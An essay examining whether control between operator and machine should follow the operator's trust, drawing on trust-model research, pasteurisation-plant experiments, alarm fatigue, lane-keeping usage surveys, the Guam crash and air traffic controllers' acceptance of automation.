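# Should control be shared between operator and machine according to the operator's trust? The arguments from acceptance and accountability

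## What allocating control by trust means, and the objection from miscalibration

Many machines can do a job by themselves or under a person's control. An inspection robot, for example, can navigate a tunnel with its own software, or an engineer above ground can steer it with a joystick. Allocating control means deciding whether the human or the machine performs a task, or has the final say, at a given moment. Designers can decide this in advance or leave it to the operator, the person who supervises or works the machine during use and can be held accountable for what happens. Some robotics researchers have built software that shifts control between operator and machine during the work, according to the operator's trust.

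Trust here is the operator's willingness to depend on the machine when it could fail. Trust-based allocation gives the machine more control when that willingness is high and less when it is low. The main objection is that people's trust in a machine can be a poor guide to how well it works. Defenders of trust-based allocation are concerned with whether people will use a machine they distrust and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

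### How a trust-based rule works

The software first needs a number for the operator's trust. No sensor measures trust directly, so the rule runs on estimated trust, a figure that the machine computes from behaviour, body signals or ratings. The survey *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) covers the usual inputs: the robot's failures, the operator's interventions, performance on the task and physiological readings. Asking the operator is simpler, but frequent questionnaires interrupt the work. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, therefore predict trust mostly from the machine's own performance. In its simplest form their update is

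T(k+1) = a·T(k) + b·P(k) + c

where T(k) is trust at step k, P(k) is the machine's performance at that step, and c stands for the surroundings, which stay constant during a session. The coefficient a sets how much of the old trust persists and b how strongly performance moves it. The model uses one set of coefficients for good performance and another for bad, because some people lose trust faster than they gain it. To find the values, the researchers had 51 people supervise a simulated formation of robots searching a 50-kilometre square for 30 survivors. A wide formation searched faster and a narrow one detected survivors more surely, and the supervisor chose the width. Participants also filled in a 14-question trust scale before each session. The researchers then fitted the model to individuals, to clusters of similar people and to the whole group, and they suggest the cluster version for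 tracking trust with little self-reporting.

Once it has an estimate of trust, the rule must turn it into an allocation. One way is to set a fixed threshold, so that the robot drives while estimated trust stays above, say, 60%, and the operator drives otherwise. Another is to let the robot drive whenever trust exceeds the operator's self-confidence, their belief in their own ability to do the task by hand. Unlike a fixed threshold, this second rule can distinguish between a novice and an expert who have the same middling trust in the robot. The novice may still prefer the robot's driving to her own, while the expert would rather take the joystick. But the rule requires estimating self-confidence as well as trust. Williams, Yuh and Jain, in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, built a model that estimates both together from the behaviour and self-reports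 of 340 participants.

Control need not jump from one party to the other, either. A rule can blend the two sets of commands, so that the robot's wheels receive

α × (machine's command) + (1 − α) × (operator's command)

with α rising as trust rises. *Reconciling Conflicting Intents*, a 2024 paper on remotely operated mobile robots, describes a scheme that varies the robot's autonomy according to trust in both directions, the human's in the robot and the robot's in the human. Its aim is to reconcile the two when their intents conflict, without giving up safety.

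In any of these versions, the operator may keep the power to override what the machine does or advises. Unlike with an ordinary on-off switch, control can also move without anyone asking for it.

### Trust and self-confidence in the pasteurisation plant

The comparison between trust and self-confidence comes from experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray ran around 1990 on a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later, similar version of the task. The operator heats orange juice by managing the flow of juice, the flow of steam and the heater setting, and tries to produce as much as possible without burning juice or having to send it round again. The operator can switch between automatic and manual control at any time. The experimenters introduce some faults in the automatic control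 and others in the manual control.

Lee's (1992) doctoral dissertation under Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments on the original plant. In the first, faults lowered trust gradually, with effects that spread over several trials. In the second, trust combined with self-confidence corresponded to how operators divided the work between themselves and the automatic controllers. A statistical model using the two ratings and a term for each person's standing bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. These figures include the contribution of the bias term as well as that of trust and self-confidence. The third experiment repeated the finding under different faults and linked the personal biases to people's general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth, operators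 checked on automation more often when they distrusted it.

Gao and Lee later put the choice into a formula. The operator's preference for automatic control at step n is

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

where T is trust and SC is self-confidence. An operator who is using the automation goes over to manual control when P falls below −θ, and goes back when P rises above +θ. In between, the operator stays with whichever is running. Trust itself moves a fixed fraction s of the way, at each step, towards what the operator currently believes the automation can do, with some random noise on top. Gao and Lee set s at 0.5 and θ at 0.27 to fit data from 24 people, and the model accounted for between 74% and 79% of the variance in four experimental conditions.

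In a made-up case with these values and no noise, trust starts at 0.9 and self-confidence at 0.5, and the automation then fails so completely that the operator's belief in it drops to zero. One step later trust is 0.45 and the preference is −0.05, which is not enough to trigger a switch. After another step trust is 0.225, the preference is −0.275, and the operator takes over. Participants tended to spend a whole trial in one mode, but when Gao and Lee set the margin θ to zero, their simulated operators switched back and forth and the fit fell to 6%. A machine that copies the human pattern faithfully will therefore also be slow to switch modes.

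Newer work supports the basic finding with some qualifications. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments, one on managing a warehouse and two on detecting hostile ships. People again used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. But how heavy the workload felt also influenced their choices, and a rule based only on trust and self-confidence omits this. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated a 1996 pasteuriser study by Bonnie Muir and Moray in which trust had seemed to start from faith in the machine. They found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. This finding concerns where trust comes from and does not challenge the comparison with self-confidence, but it is a reason not to treat every result from the simulated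 plant as settled.

### From a description of operators to a design

All of this describes what people do when they decide whether they or the machine has control, but it does not establish that they choose well. Trust-based allocation turns the description into a design rule, and this step is easy to miss because the mathematics hardly changes.

Saeidi and Wang (2015), in *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems*, propose a scheme that switches a robot between manual and autonomous control according to the operator's modelled trust and self-confidence, following the logic of the pasteurisation experiments. The scheme models both from "objective and unbiased" measures of how the human and the robot work together, rather than from the operator's own ratings. Saeidi and Wang also provide tools for analysing its long-run effects on performance and workload.

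Saeidi and Wang report that their scheme captured the pattern in which people allocate control in their experiments. But a scheme could pass that test by reproducing people's mistakes along with their good decisions. They seem aware of this, since the same paper adds an algorithm to correct the human pattern. It uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead with a mathematical model, to lead the operator gradually towards a different allocation with better overall performance. The evidence for this algorithm comes from simulations. A designer would not need such an algorithm if they expected operators' trust to allocate control correctly.

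### Trust, reliance, acceptance and endorsement

Four attitudes and behaviours are easy to run together here, and arguments for trust-based allocation often slide from one to another.

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Willingness to depend on a machine comes slightly later in this sequence than the attitude, but both are states of mind. An operator trusts the robot if they are content to let it pass close to a gas pipe, knowing that it could hit the pipe.

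Reliance is the operator's act of leaving the task to the machine. Suppose an operator has to look after three robots but can control only two at once. She leaves the third to drive itself although she expects it to hit something, so she relies on it without trusting it. Lee and See note that an operator may also trust automation without relying on it, because she has no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Patton's review of the literature concludes that trust and use of automation correlate too weakly for either to serve as a measure of the other. Software that infers trust from use would overestimate how much the overworked operator trusts the third robot.

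Acceptance is willingness to have a system in place and leave it on. A driver who turns on lane-keeping the day she collects her car, and never returns to the setting, has accepted it. She may have made that decision long before she reaches any particular bend in the road, and we can infer little from it about what she would want on that bend.

Endorsement requires more of a person than trust does, because she must consider how the machine should act, agree that it should act that way, and be ready to answer for that agreement. For example, an operator endorses a robot's driving if she studies its record on rubble, decides that it should drive there at walking pace, and signs the plan knowing that she will have to explain any damage. She could do so while feeling uneasy, and she could also trust a robot for years without ever considering whether it should act as it does.

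A trust-based rule allocates control according to an estimate of the first of these. Showing that this also secures any of the other three requires further argument.

### The objection from miscalibration

Reliability is how often the machine performs the task correctly in the conditions at hand. Miscalibration is a mismatch between trust and reliability. Overtrust is more trust than the machine's reliability warrants, and undertrust is less. Lee and See describe cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Such rejection is an example of disuse, which is ignoring, switching off or not using automation that would have helped.

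Trust-based allocation gives the machine control where the operator trusts it. The objection is that operators sometimes trust a machine with tasks they do better themselves, and distrust it with tasks it does better. The rule then assigns the task to the worse performer, even though a designer who knew how well each performs could have assigned it to the better one.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the loss. An inspection robot works in a damaged building with clear corridors and zones of rubble. It collides in 2% of corridor runs and 12% of rubble runs when it drives itself, and in 5% and 6% when its operator drives it by hand. Corridors and rubble account for equal numbers of runs. The operator once saw the robot clip a door frame and has distrusted it in corridors ever since, but she has been lucky with it on rubble and trusts it there.

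| Who drives | Corridors | Rubble | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better driver in each zone | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| The operator everywhere | 5% | 6% | 5.5% |
| The robot everywhere | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| Trust-based rule with this operator | 5% | 12% | 8.5% |

The trust-based rule leads to more than twice as many collisions as the best allocation. It also does worse than letting either the operator or the machine drive everywhere.

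This operator is an extreme case, since her trust puts the wrong driver in charge in both zones. Suppose instead that it puts the right driver in charge in some share p of runs, the same share in each zone. The collision rate is then 8.5 − 4.5p per cent. This equals the 5.5% rate of all-manual driving when p is two-thirds, so the rule beats manual control only if her trust picks the better driver in more than two-thirds of runs. Her trust can fall short of that without being reversed. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how far a person's trust distinguishes between the parts and modes of a system. An operator with very little of it has one level of trust for the whole robot, so a rule that follows her trust will let the robot drive everywhere or nowhere, and neither achieves the 4% collision rate that was available.

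But miscalibration does harm only when it changes who drives. Under a rule that compares trust with self-confidence, an operator could think the robot somewhat worse in corridors than it is and still rate it above herself, so the robot would still drive there. An operator who judges the robot accurately can also cause a bad allocation by overrating her own driving. The allocation is right when trust and self-confidence rank the robot and the operator in the same order as their actual records. When they don't, the loss is the gap between those records, which is three percentage points in the corridors and six in the rubble.

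The pasteurisation plant simulation supplied early evidence that operators get the order wrong. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) examined what operators did before severe accidents. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators correctly took over by hand. When disturbances spoiled their manual control, very few switched to the automation, even when continuing by hand led to catastrophic failure. Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort does not explain this. Lee and Moray attributed it to a bias towards persisting with manual control. Gao and Lee, however, found that a starting bias towards automation fitted their data best. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns where people begin and the other what they do once they have taken over, but together they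 make it hard for a designer to correct for human error by adding a constant to everyone's trust.

A trust-based rule can also prolong undertrust. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can judge while it is not in charge from automation that they can judge only by using it, such as the automatic sorter on a photocopier. In their model, when an operator cannot see what the automation would do, her belief in it drifts back towards its initial level. In the corridors, the rule has an operator who distrusts the robot drive, so she never sees it manage a corridor and continues to distrust it. Overtrust is less stable because the robot then drives and the operator can see its collisions. Even that correction may come late if operators watch trusted automation less closely, as Lee's fourth experiment suggests.

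Engineers who build these schemes know the problem. Wang (2017), in slides on trust-based control of robots, notes that improper trust leads to disproportionate allocation of control and worse performance, and proposes objective measures of trust as the remedy. Such measures may well reduce collisions, but they do so by basing the estimate of trust less on what the operator feels and more on how the robot has performed. It is then unclear how much the estimate still reflects the operator's own judgment.

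If only collisions mattered, the objection would be enough to prefer allocation by reliability wherever someone knows the reliabilities. The case for allocation by trust therefore rests on three other arguments. The argument from disuse is that operators switch off or work around automation they distrust, so an allocation that looks better in theory may do less good in practice than one they will leave running. The argument from responsibility is that the person who answers for the outcome should have some authority over who acts, meaning the power to decide or to overrule. The third argument is from meaningful human control, which is enough control to keep people morally and legally responsible for what an automated system does. It holds that such control requires the responsible person's endorsement, so a machine should hold back when that person does not trust it.

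## The argument that distrusted automation gets switched off

The argument from disuse accepts that operators misjudge machines. It is concerned with what they then do to a machine they have misjudged:

1. Operators can switch off, ignore or work around an automated system.
2. They do so when they distrust it.
3. A system that someone has switched off, ignored or bypassed protects nobody.
4. So a machine should take no more control than its operator trusts it with.

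The inspection robot drives corridors better than its operator does, so a designer who knows the collision figures would have it drive every corridor. But if the operator distrusts it there so much that she disables its software altogether, she ends up driving the corridors by hand anyway. She also loses everything else the software did, such as stopping the robot before it hits a wall. If the robot had left the corridors to her, she would at least have kept the emergency stop.

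### Whether operators can escape a system

Designers decide how easily people can switch a system off. Some carmakers provide a button for the lane-keeping system, and others put the control in a settings menu. Many newer cars do not let the driver disable automatic emergency braking. *Driver assist technology saves lives* (Haghani, Vij and colleagues, 2025) describes a middle course in which the driver of most modern cars can switch lane keeping off during a drive, but it usually comes back on at the next start. Manufacturers design it this way to meet safety regulations and keep their crash-safety ratings.

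People can still ignore or work around a system that they can't switch off. Many hospitals have nurses scan barcodes before giving a drug, to check that the right patient gets the right dose. The review *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* summarises a study by van der Veen and colleagues, who observed 272 nurses giving 5,793 doses under such a scheme and saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of cases. This supports the claim that people can get round a safeguard, but it is little evidence that they do so out of distrust, since a nurse in a hurry may bypass a scanner that she considers accurate.

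The first premise therefore holds for most machines that leave a person something to do. It is weakest for a system like emergency braking, which acts within moments and does not need the driver's cooperation. If a designer can make such a system impossible to disable, the argument from disuse gives no reason to limit its control.

### Why rare hazards produce so many false alarms

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, contrast disuse with misuse, which is relying on automation too much. They call it abuse when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who have to work with the result, and this can encourage disuse.

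According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Designers often set the alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate, which is how often the hazard occurs. When a hazard is rare, even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms.

Suppose a collision warning checks 100,000 moments of driving, and a collision is imminent in ten of them. The system detects 99% of real hazards and gives a false alarm in only 1% of safe moments. The driver will hear about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones. In general,

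share of alarms that are true = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b))

where b is the base rate, h is the share of hazards that the system detects and f is the share of safe moments that set it off. Here b is 0.0001, h is 0.99 and f is 0.01, so just under 1% of alarms are true. If engineers cut f to a tenth of its value, the share rises only to 9%. For half the alarms to be true, f would have to fall to about one in 10,000, which is as rare as the hazard itself.

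Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more hazards. If the change that cuts f to 0.1% also cuts h to 80%, the driver hears about 100 false alarms instead of 1,000, and the system misses two collisions in ten. A missed collision does far more harm than an unnecessary beep, so a designer who considers each alarm separately has reason to keep the system sensitive, even though the driver then hears all 1,000 false alarms.

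Hospital figures are in the same range as the invented ones. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of research on intensive care, cites estimates that 72% to 99% of patient-monitor alarms are clinically irrelevant or call for no action. Another review, *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, links the time nurses spend on false alarms to lower trust in the equipment and to alarms being switched off. In one study it covers, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

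This is the best support for the second premise, and it holds even if operators are rational. A driver who has heard 1,000 false alarms and ten true ones is right to expect the next alarm to be false. Her low trust is well calibrated, but she would still be wrong to ignore the alarm. When it sounds, the chance of a collision rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 100, which is surely worth a glance at the road.

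Whether her trust is accurate also depends on which record it is compared with. The system is right in 99% of the moments it checks, because it correctly does nothing in nearly all of them. Drivers don't notice those moments. They learn about the system from its alarms, 99% of which are false.

### What drivers do with lane-keeping systems

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, have studied disuse by inspecting cars that owners bring in for servicing. The inspections show how people set their cars, which may differ from what they would report in a survey.

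An early round covered 184 Hondas at two dealerships. Each car had a forward collision warning and a lane departure warning, which sounds when the car leaves its lane without a turn signal. Automotive Fleet's *Many Drivers Turn Off Lane Departure Warning* (2016) reported that two-thirds of the cars had the lane warning off, but only one had the collision warning off. A general dislike of automation cannot explain this difference, because both systems were in the same cars. The researchers suggested that many drivers forget to signal when they change lanes and so set off alarms they consider false. They also noted that the lane warning was much easier to switch off in these Hondas, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

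Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018), in *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, looked at 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers in 2016. Lane systems were on in 51% of them, compared with 93% for front crash prevention and 99% for blind spot monitoring. According to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), 54% of warning systems that vibrated were on, compared with 46% of those that beeped. The lane system was on in 86% of Volvo XC90s, where turning it off took several steps in a menu.

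Use was much higher in the next survey. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports on 2,384 vehicles from six manufacturers, which observers checked at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, between August and October 2023. Lane systems were on in 87% of the vehicles, ranging from 56% to 99% by manufacturer. Part of the rise comes from the choice of cars, since Mazdas and Volvos, which had high rates, each made up about a third of the sample. But use also rose among Fords, Hondas and Volvos compared with each brand's earlier figure.

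The systems had changed in the meantime. In the 2016 survey, 44% of the vehicles could steer or brake themselves back into the lane, and by 2023, 99% could. Most manufacturers now warned drivers by vibrating the steering wheel. Hyundai and Kia, which still relied mainly on sound, had the highest share of systems switched off. Slightly over half the cars now had the control in a settings menu, whereas in the 2016 survey every model except the XC90 had a one-press button. After adjusting for manufacturer, mileage and several other factors, Cox and colleagues found that systems with the control in a menu were 15% more likely to be on than systems with a button.

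Cox described the new designs as "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying" in IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024). Making a system less annoying gives the driver less reason to object, whereas making it harder to turn off only makes her objection harder to act on. A driver might find the steering corrections mildly irritating and doubt that they do any good. She would press a button to stop them, but she would not search through three screens of settings while her passengers wait. Her car then counts as one with the system on, although she trusts it no more than before.

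Factory settings have a similar effect. Cox and colleagues found audible speed warnings turned on in only 14% of the 763 cars that had them, and in 2% of the Mazdas. The owner's manual for one Mazda model says the warnings are off by default, so many of those owners may never have chosen a setting. The rise in lane-keeping use from 51% to 87% therefore does not establish an equal rise in trust, and software that inferred trust from the setting would often be wrong. Some Mazdas also have a button that pauses lane keeping until the next start. The observers recorded only the lasting setting, so they could not tell how often drivers used the button.

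The settings do seem to stay in place until the moments when they matter. Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt, in *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, studied data recorders from Hondas that had crashed. Just before the crash, about twice as many of these cars had their collision systems on as had their lane systems on. This supports the third premise in its simplest form, since a lane system that is off cannot keep the car from drifting.

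### Annoyance as a rival to distrust

Many of these findings suggest a reply to the argument, which is that people may switch systems off because they find them annoying, and trust may have little to do with it. A driver who hears a beep when she changes lanes without signalling may have complete confidence in the sensor, which worked as designed, but no use for the alert. If this is typical, designers can solve the problem with better alerts and need not give the machine less control.

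The owners' explanations mostly fit this reply. Reagan and colleagues found that drivers who had their lane systems off were more likely to consider the warnings distracting and unnecessary. Calling the warnings distracting is a complaint about annoyance, but a driver who calls them unnecessary could mean that she keeps her lane well enough by herself. That is closer to the self-confidence that operators of the pasteurisation plant weighed against their trust.

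An experiment in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) measured more directly how often people cite distrust. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. After each judgment, they saw an automated detector's answer. At the end, they could earn cafeteria coupons for correct answers on ten random trials, and had to choose whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers.

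This disuse left the students worse off, and no annoying alarm prompted it. Yet in one of the experiments, only 23% of the students who explained their choice in writing said that they trusted the detector less than themselves. The real share may be higher, since people do not always write down every reason. Still, such a low share needs explaining if all disuse comes from distrust.

Showing people the machine's verdict before they answer could reverse the problem. When students in a related experiment saw the detector's verdict first, they made errors in 27% of the cases where it was wrong and 13% of those where it was right, so they erred more often by following it than by ignoring it. The comparison is loose because the two experiments measured disuse in different ways, but it suggests that a designer can change how much people rely on a machine without changing its accuracy or how much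 control it has.

The reply that drivers switch systems off out of annoyance has limits, because annoyance and distrust often have the same cause. Reagan, Cicchino and Montalbano, in *Exploring Relationships Between Observed Activation Rates and Functional Attributes*, tested lane systems from four manufacturers by deliberately letting cars drift. Volvo and Chevrolet drivers left their systems on more, and those brands' systems steered earlier and were better at keeping the car from going far over the line. A system that works well gives drivers less to complain about and more reason to trust it, so this kind of study cannot show whether drivers leave it on because they are less annoyed or because they trust it more. Haghani and colleagues report that drivers cite both frustration and mistrust, and that some switch a system off after a single bad experience.

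Drug allergy alerts in hospitals show how hard it can be to tell the explanations apart. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined every allergy alert that prescribers received at a large Alabama hospital in 2023. The software interrupted an order whenever the drug matched, or was related to, something in the patient's allergy record. It issued 101,492 alerts for 9,111 patients, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

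Many of those overrides were probably right. The prescribed drug exactly matched the one in the allergy record in only 9.7% of cases. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be a justified clinical decision, so a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness.

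But prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same as the 98.9% for other alerts. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often anticipate the false alerts and choose a meaningless reason to dismiss them. Whatever started this habit, it no longer depends much on what a particular alert is about. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts, because the patients seem to tolerate the drugs. That would be the kind of redesign proposed in the reply from annoyance. It is unclear whether prescribers would then start reading the remaining alerts. If they did not, the cause would be distrust that persisted after the false alarms were gone.

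### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into high ground at night as it approached the airport at Guam. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to *Boeing 747-300*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The approach radar had a safety system to alert controllers when an aircraft descended, or was about to descend, below a safe altitude, but it gave no alert because the FAA had suppressed it.

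The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how this happened in its *Aircraft Accident Report*. The air traffic facility at Guam asked for a change to the software, and the FAA's regional office approved it. From February 1995, the new software blocked all alerts within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The system covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, so it now worked only in a ring one mile wide, far from the runway. FAA representatives described the change as a temporary solution to nuisance warnings, but the agency could not give investigators the specific reasons for it. FAA inspectors noted the change in 1995 but required no action, and the report of an April 1997 inspection did not mention it.

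The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who prepared for and monitored the approach inadequately, and named the suppressed warning as a contributing factor. It found that a working alert could have given the tower controller a chance to warn the crew, and the crew a chance to avoid the crash (FAA, *KAL801 Findings*, 2022). A separate system on another radar displayed a visual warning, but only about six seconds before impact.

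The case fits the first three premises well. People found a safety system unreliable and a nuisance, they disabled it, and it was unavailable when an aircraft needed it. But a rule that adjusted the machine's control to the operator's trust would not have helped, because the system had lost the organisation's acceptance. Managers and engineers had decided to suppress the alerts more than two years earlier, and the controllers on duty that night could not have restored the warning by trusting it more.

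The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, once it had adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms. Controllers still got about 18 nuisance alarms a day, but better design had made the system tolerable enough to leave on.

### From disuse to less control

Even if operators switch off machines they distrust, two more assumptions are needed to conclude that a distrusted machine should take less control. The first is that operators will leave it on if it does. The second is that the machine will still do enough good in its smaller role to make up for the benefit lost by reducing its control. That depends on how likely the operator would be to switch it off if it kept more control, a calculation that belongs with the rules that combine trust and reliability.

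In both car surveys, drivers were more likely to keep lane systems that intervened than systems that only warned, which counts against the assumption that people prefer systems with less control. Lane departure prevention turns the wheel or brakes, while a lane warning leaves all the steering to the driver. Cox and colleagues put the difference at 54% after adjustment, though their sample included only 22 cars that could only warn. The earlier survey, which had many more such cars, found a difference of 35% in the same direction. The FAA also suppressed the altitude warning at Guam, although that system had no control over any aircraft.

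Other evidence supports the argument. Haghani and colleagues report that nearly 45% of drivers have turned lane-keeping assistance off at some point. Some dislike feeling the wheel tug against their hands, and tests in Australasia found cars whose abrupt steering was hard to override and made drivers feel out of control. These drivers object to the machine's control itself, so they might leave on a system that gave way more readily. The argument is therefore stronger for drivers who object to being overruled than for those who object to a beep, because yielding addresses only the first complaint.

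The menu switch raises a different difficulty for the argument from disuse. If all that matters is that the system stays on, manufacturers can make the switch hard to find and still give the machine full control. Many people will object to getting drivers to use a system by exploiting their impatience with menus. But that objection concerns the driver's right to decide, and the argument from disuse is based only on the protection people lose when a system is off. Someone who thinks the driver should have a real choice needs the argument from responsibility.

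People also defeat safeguards because they trust a machine too much. Cars that can steer and control their speed on motorways usually check whether the driver is paying attention. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study in which the chance that a driver showed signs of inattention more than doubled after a month with Volvo's system. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that drivers learn to get round the attention checks. A driver who does this works around one part of the automation because she trusts another part. If the manufacturer responded by removing every check that drivers resist, the car would be in control with less supervision when the driver is least likely to notice a mistake.

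The argument from disuse is therefore most plausible where operators can always overrule the machine and where they resist it because it takes control. Fighter pilots whose aircraft can pull up automatically to avoid the ground, and air traffic controllers who receive automated advice on keeping aircraft apart, are much better tests of the argument than drivers with a beeping dashboard.

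## What operators' acceptance depends on

A premise of the argument from disuse is that operators refuse automation because they distrust it. If this is true, an operator's trust in automation should help predict whether she will accept more of it. Marek Bekier tested this on air traffic controllers, who keep aircraft a safe distance apart.

### Trust and controllers' willingness

In the doctoral thesis *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier measured how willing controllers were to accept automation in their role. The traditional predictors, such as trust and job satisfaction, explained between 4% and 7% of the variance in that willingness. For a single predictor, 7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. An employer who knew only how much a controller trusted automation could say little about whether she would welcome more of it.

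This seems to conflict with Lee's model of the pasteurisation plant, in which trust, self-confidence and personal bias accounted for more than 60% of the variance in reliance. But Lee's participants had a working machine and chose whether to leave the heating to it, while Bekier's controllers considered how much automation they would have in their job, which is a matter of acceptance. Trust may well predict reliance better than it predicts acceptance. That would be awkward for trust-based allocation, because an operator could still oppose having the system at all even if its rule followed her trust closely all day.

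Bekier also found that, as automation increases, controllers stop accepting it at the point where the machine takes the decision away from them. Software does this if, for example, it chooses how to separate two aircraft and sends its choice to the pilots, rather than listing three options for the controller to choose from. When Bekier repeated the exercise with people who were not controllers, they stopped accepting automation at the same point, so professional pride is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

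A rule that gives the machine more control as trust rises will cross this line at some level of trust. The controller might then object just when the software estimates that her trust is highest. Greater trust could move the line for some people, but the figure of 4% to 7% suggests that the shift is small.

In *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) looked for what trust had left unexplained about controllers' acceptance of automation. They interviewed 20 controllers at one European air navigation provider, with an average of 15 years in the job. Radar work, including detecting and resolving conflicts (pairs of aircraft that will come too close unless someone intervenes), made up 38.5% of the answers about what motivated them. The most common complaint was having no traffic. The controllers wanted automation to take over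 the boring tasks and leave them the conflicts. Over half of the features they would insist on in a new tool concerned ease of use.

However, what people ask for in interviews may not determine their acceptance. Bekier's thesis found that ease of use, functionality and quality helped very little in predicting acceptance among people who were not controllers.

All 20 controllers also said that automation could not do their core tasks better than a human. Bekier and colleagues concede that the question was leading, but the unanimous answer still shows how trust could matter more than the 4% to 7% implies. If every controller thinks she resolves conflicts better than any machine, that belief could be the main reason they all resist automating the task, yet it would explain none of the variation between them. Bekier's figure is therefore good evidence that trust does not separate willing controllers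 from unwilling ones, but much weaker evidence that controllers would accept a machine they all distrusted.

Designers also cannot count on operators to accept a system once they have tried it. Bekier and Molesworth later found that exposure to automation made people less accepting of higher levels of it.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers might accept a machine that worked the way they do. A project called MUFASA tested this with 16 professional controllers, who first resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. When they came back, software suggested a solution to each conflict, and they could accept it or use one of their own. The controllers did not know that half of the suggestions were replays of their own earlier solutions, and the other half were adequate but different solutions by other participants (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015, *Air Traffic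 Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*).

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) report in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* that controllers accepted suggestions more often, and responded to them faster, when the suggestions matched their own solutions. They still rejected almost 25% of these matching suggestions.

When a controller rejects software's suggestion of a solution she once thought good enough to use, it looks like prejudice against machines. If she turned it down because software proposed it, better software would not have changed her mind. But she might have preferred another solution that day, in which case we can't infer anything about her trust from the rejection. Or the display might not have let her see why the suggestion made sense.

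In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested all three explanations on 14 Swedish participants, nine of them trainees. To measure consistency, they presented the same conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. In this conflict, two aircraft approached the same point at right angles, at the same speed and from the same distance, so neither was the obvious one to turn.

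Eight of the 14 participants turned aircraft A in two of the runs and aircraft B in the other two. But most were consistent in how they turned the aircraft they picked. Seven always turned it behind the other aircraft, and four always turned it in front.

An exact replay can therefore differ from what a controller would choose, even when she is following her usual habit. Suppose she always sends one aircraft behind the other but picks the aircraft at random. Half of the replays will be suggestions to turn the aircraft she would have left alone. This inconsistency could produce a 25% rejection rate even if controllers did not distrust the machine. Nobody has shown that it did, and the comparison is rough because some of the matching suggestions in MUFASA were averages of several solutions.

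The test was too small to settle whether controllers were biased against automation. Five experienced controllers were told before one run that the suggestions came from a controller, and before another that they came from automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so acceptance could barely differ between the runs. In a questionnaire, they rated the same suggestions as slightly safer and less risky when these were attributed to a controller.

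Two participants also reported that they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with. Software that estimated trust from the controllers' clicks would have counted those acceptances as trust.

The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. One showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed this for every speed at once. The trainees found the reasoning behind a suggestion easier to understand with the fuller version. They accepted 26 of 36 suggestions, and the version they used made no difference to the number they accepted.

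### A personalised assistant

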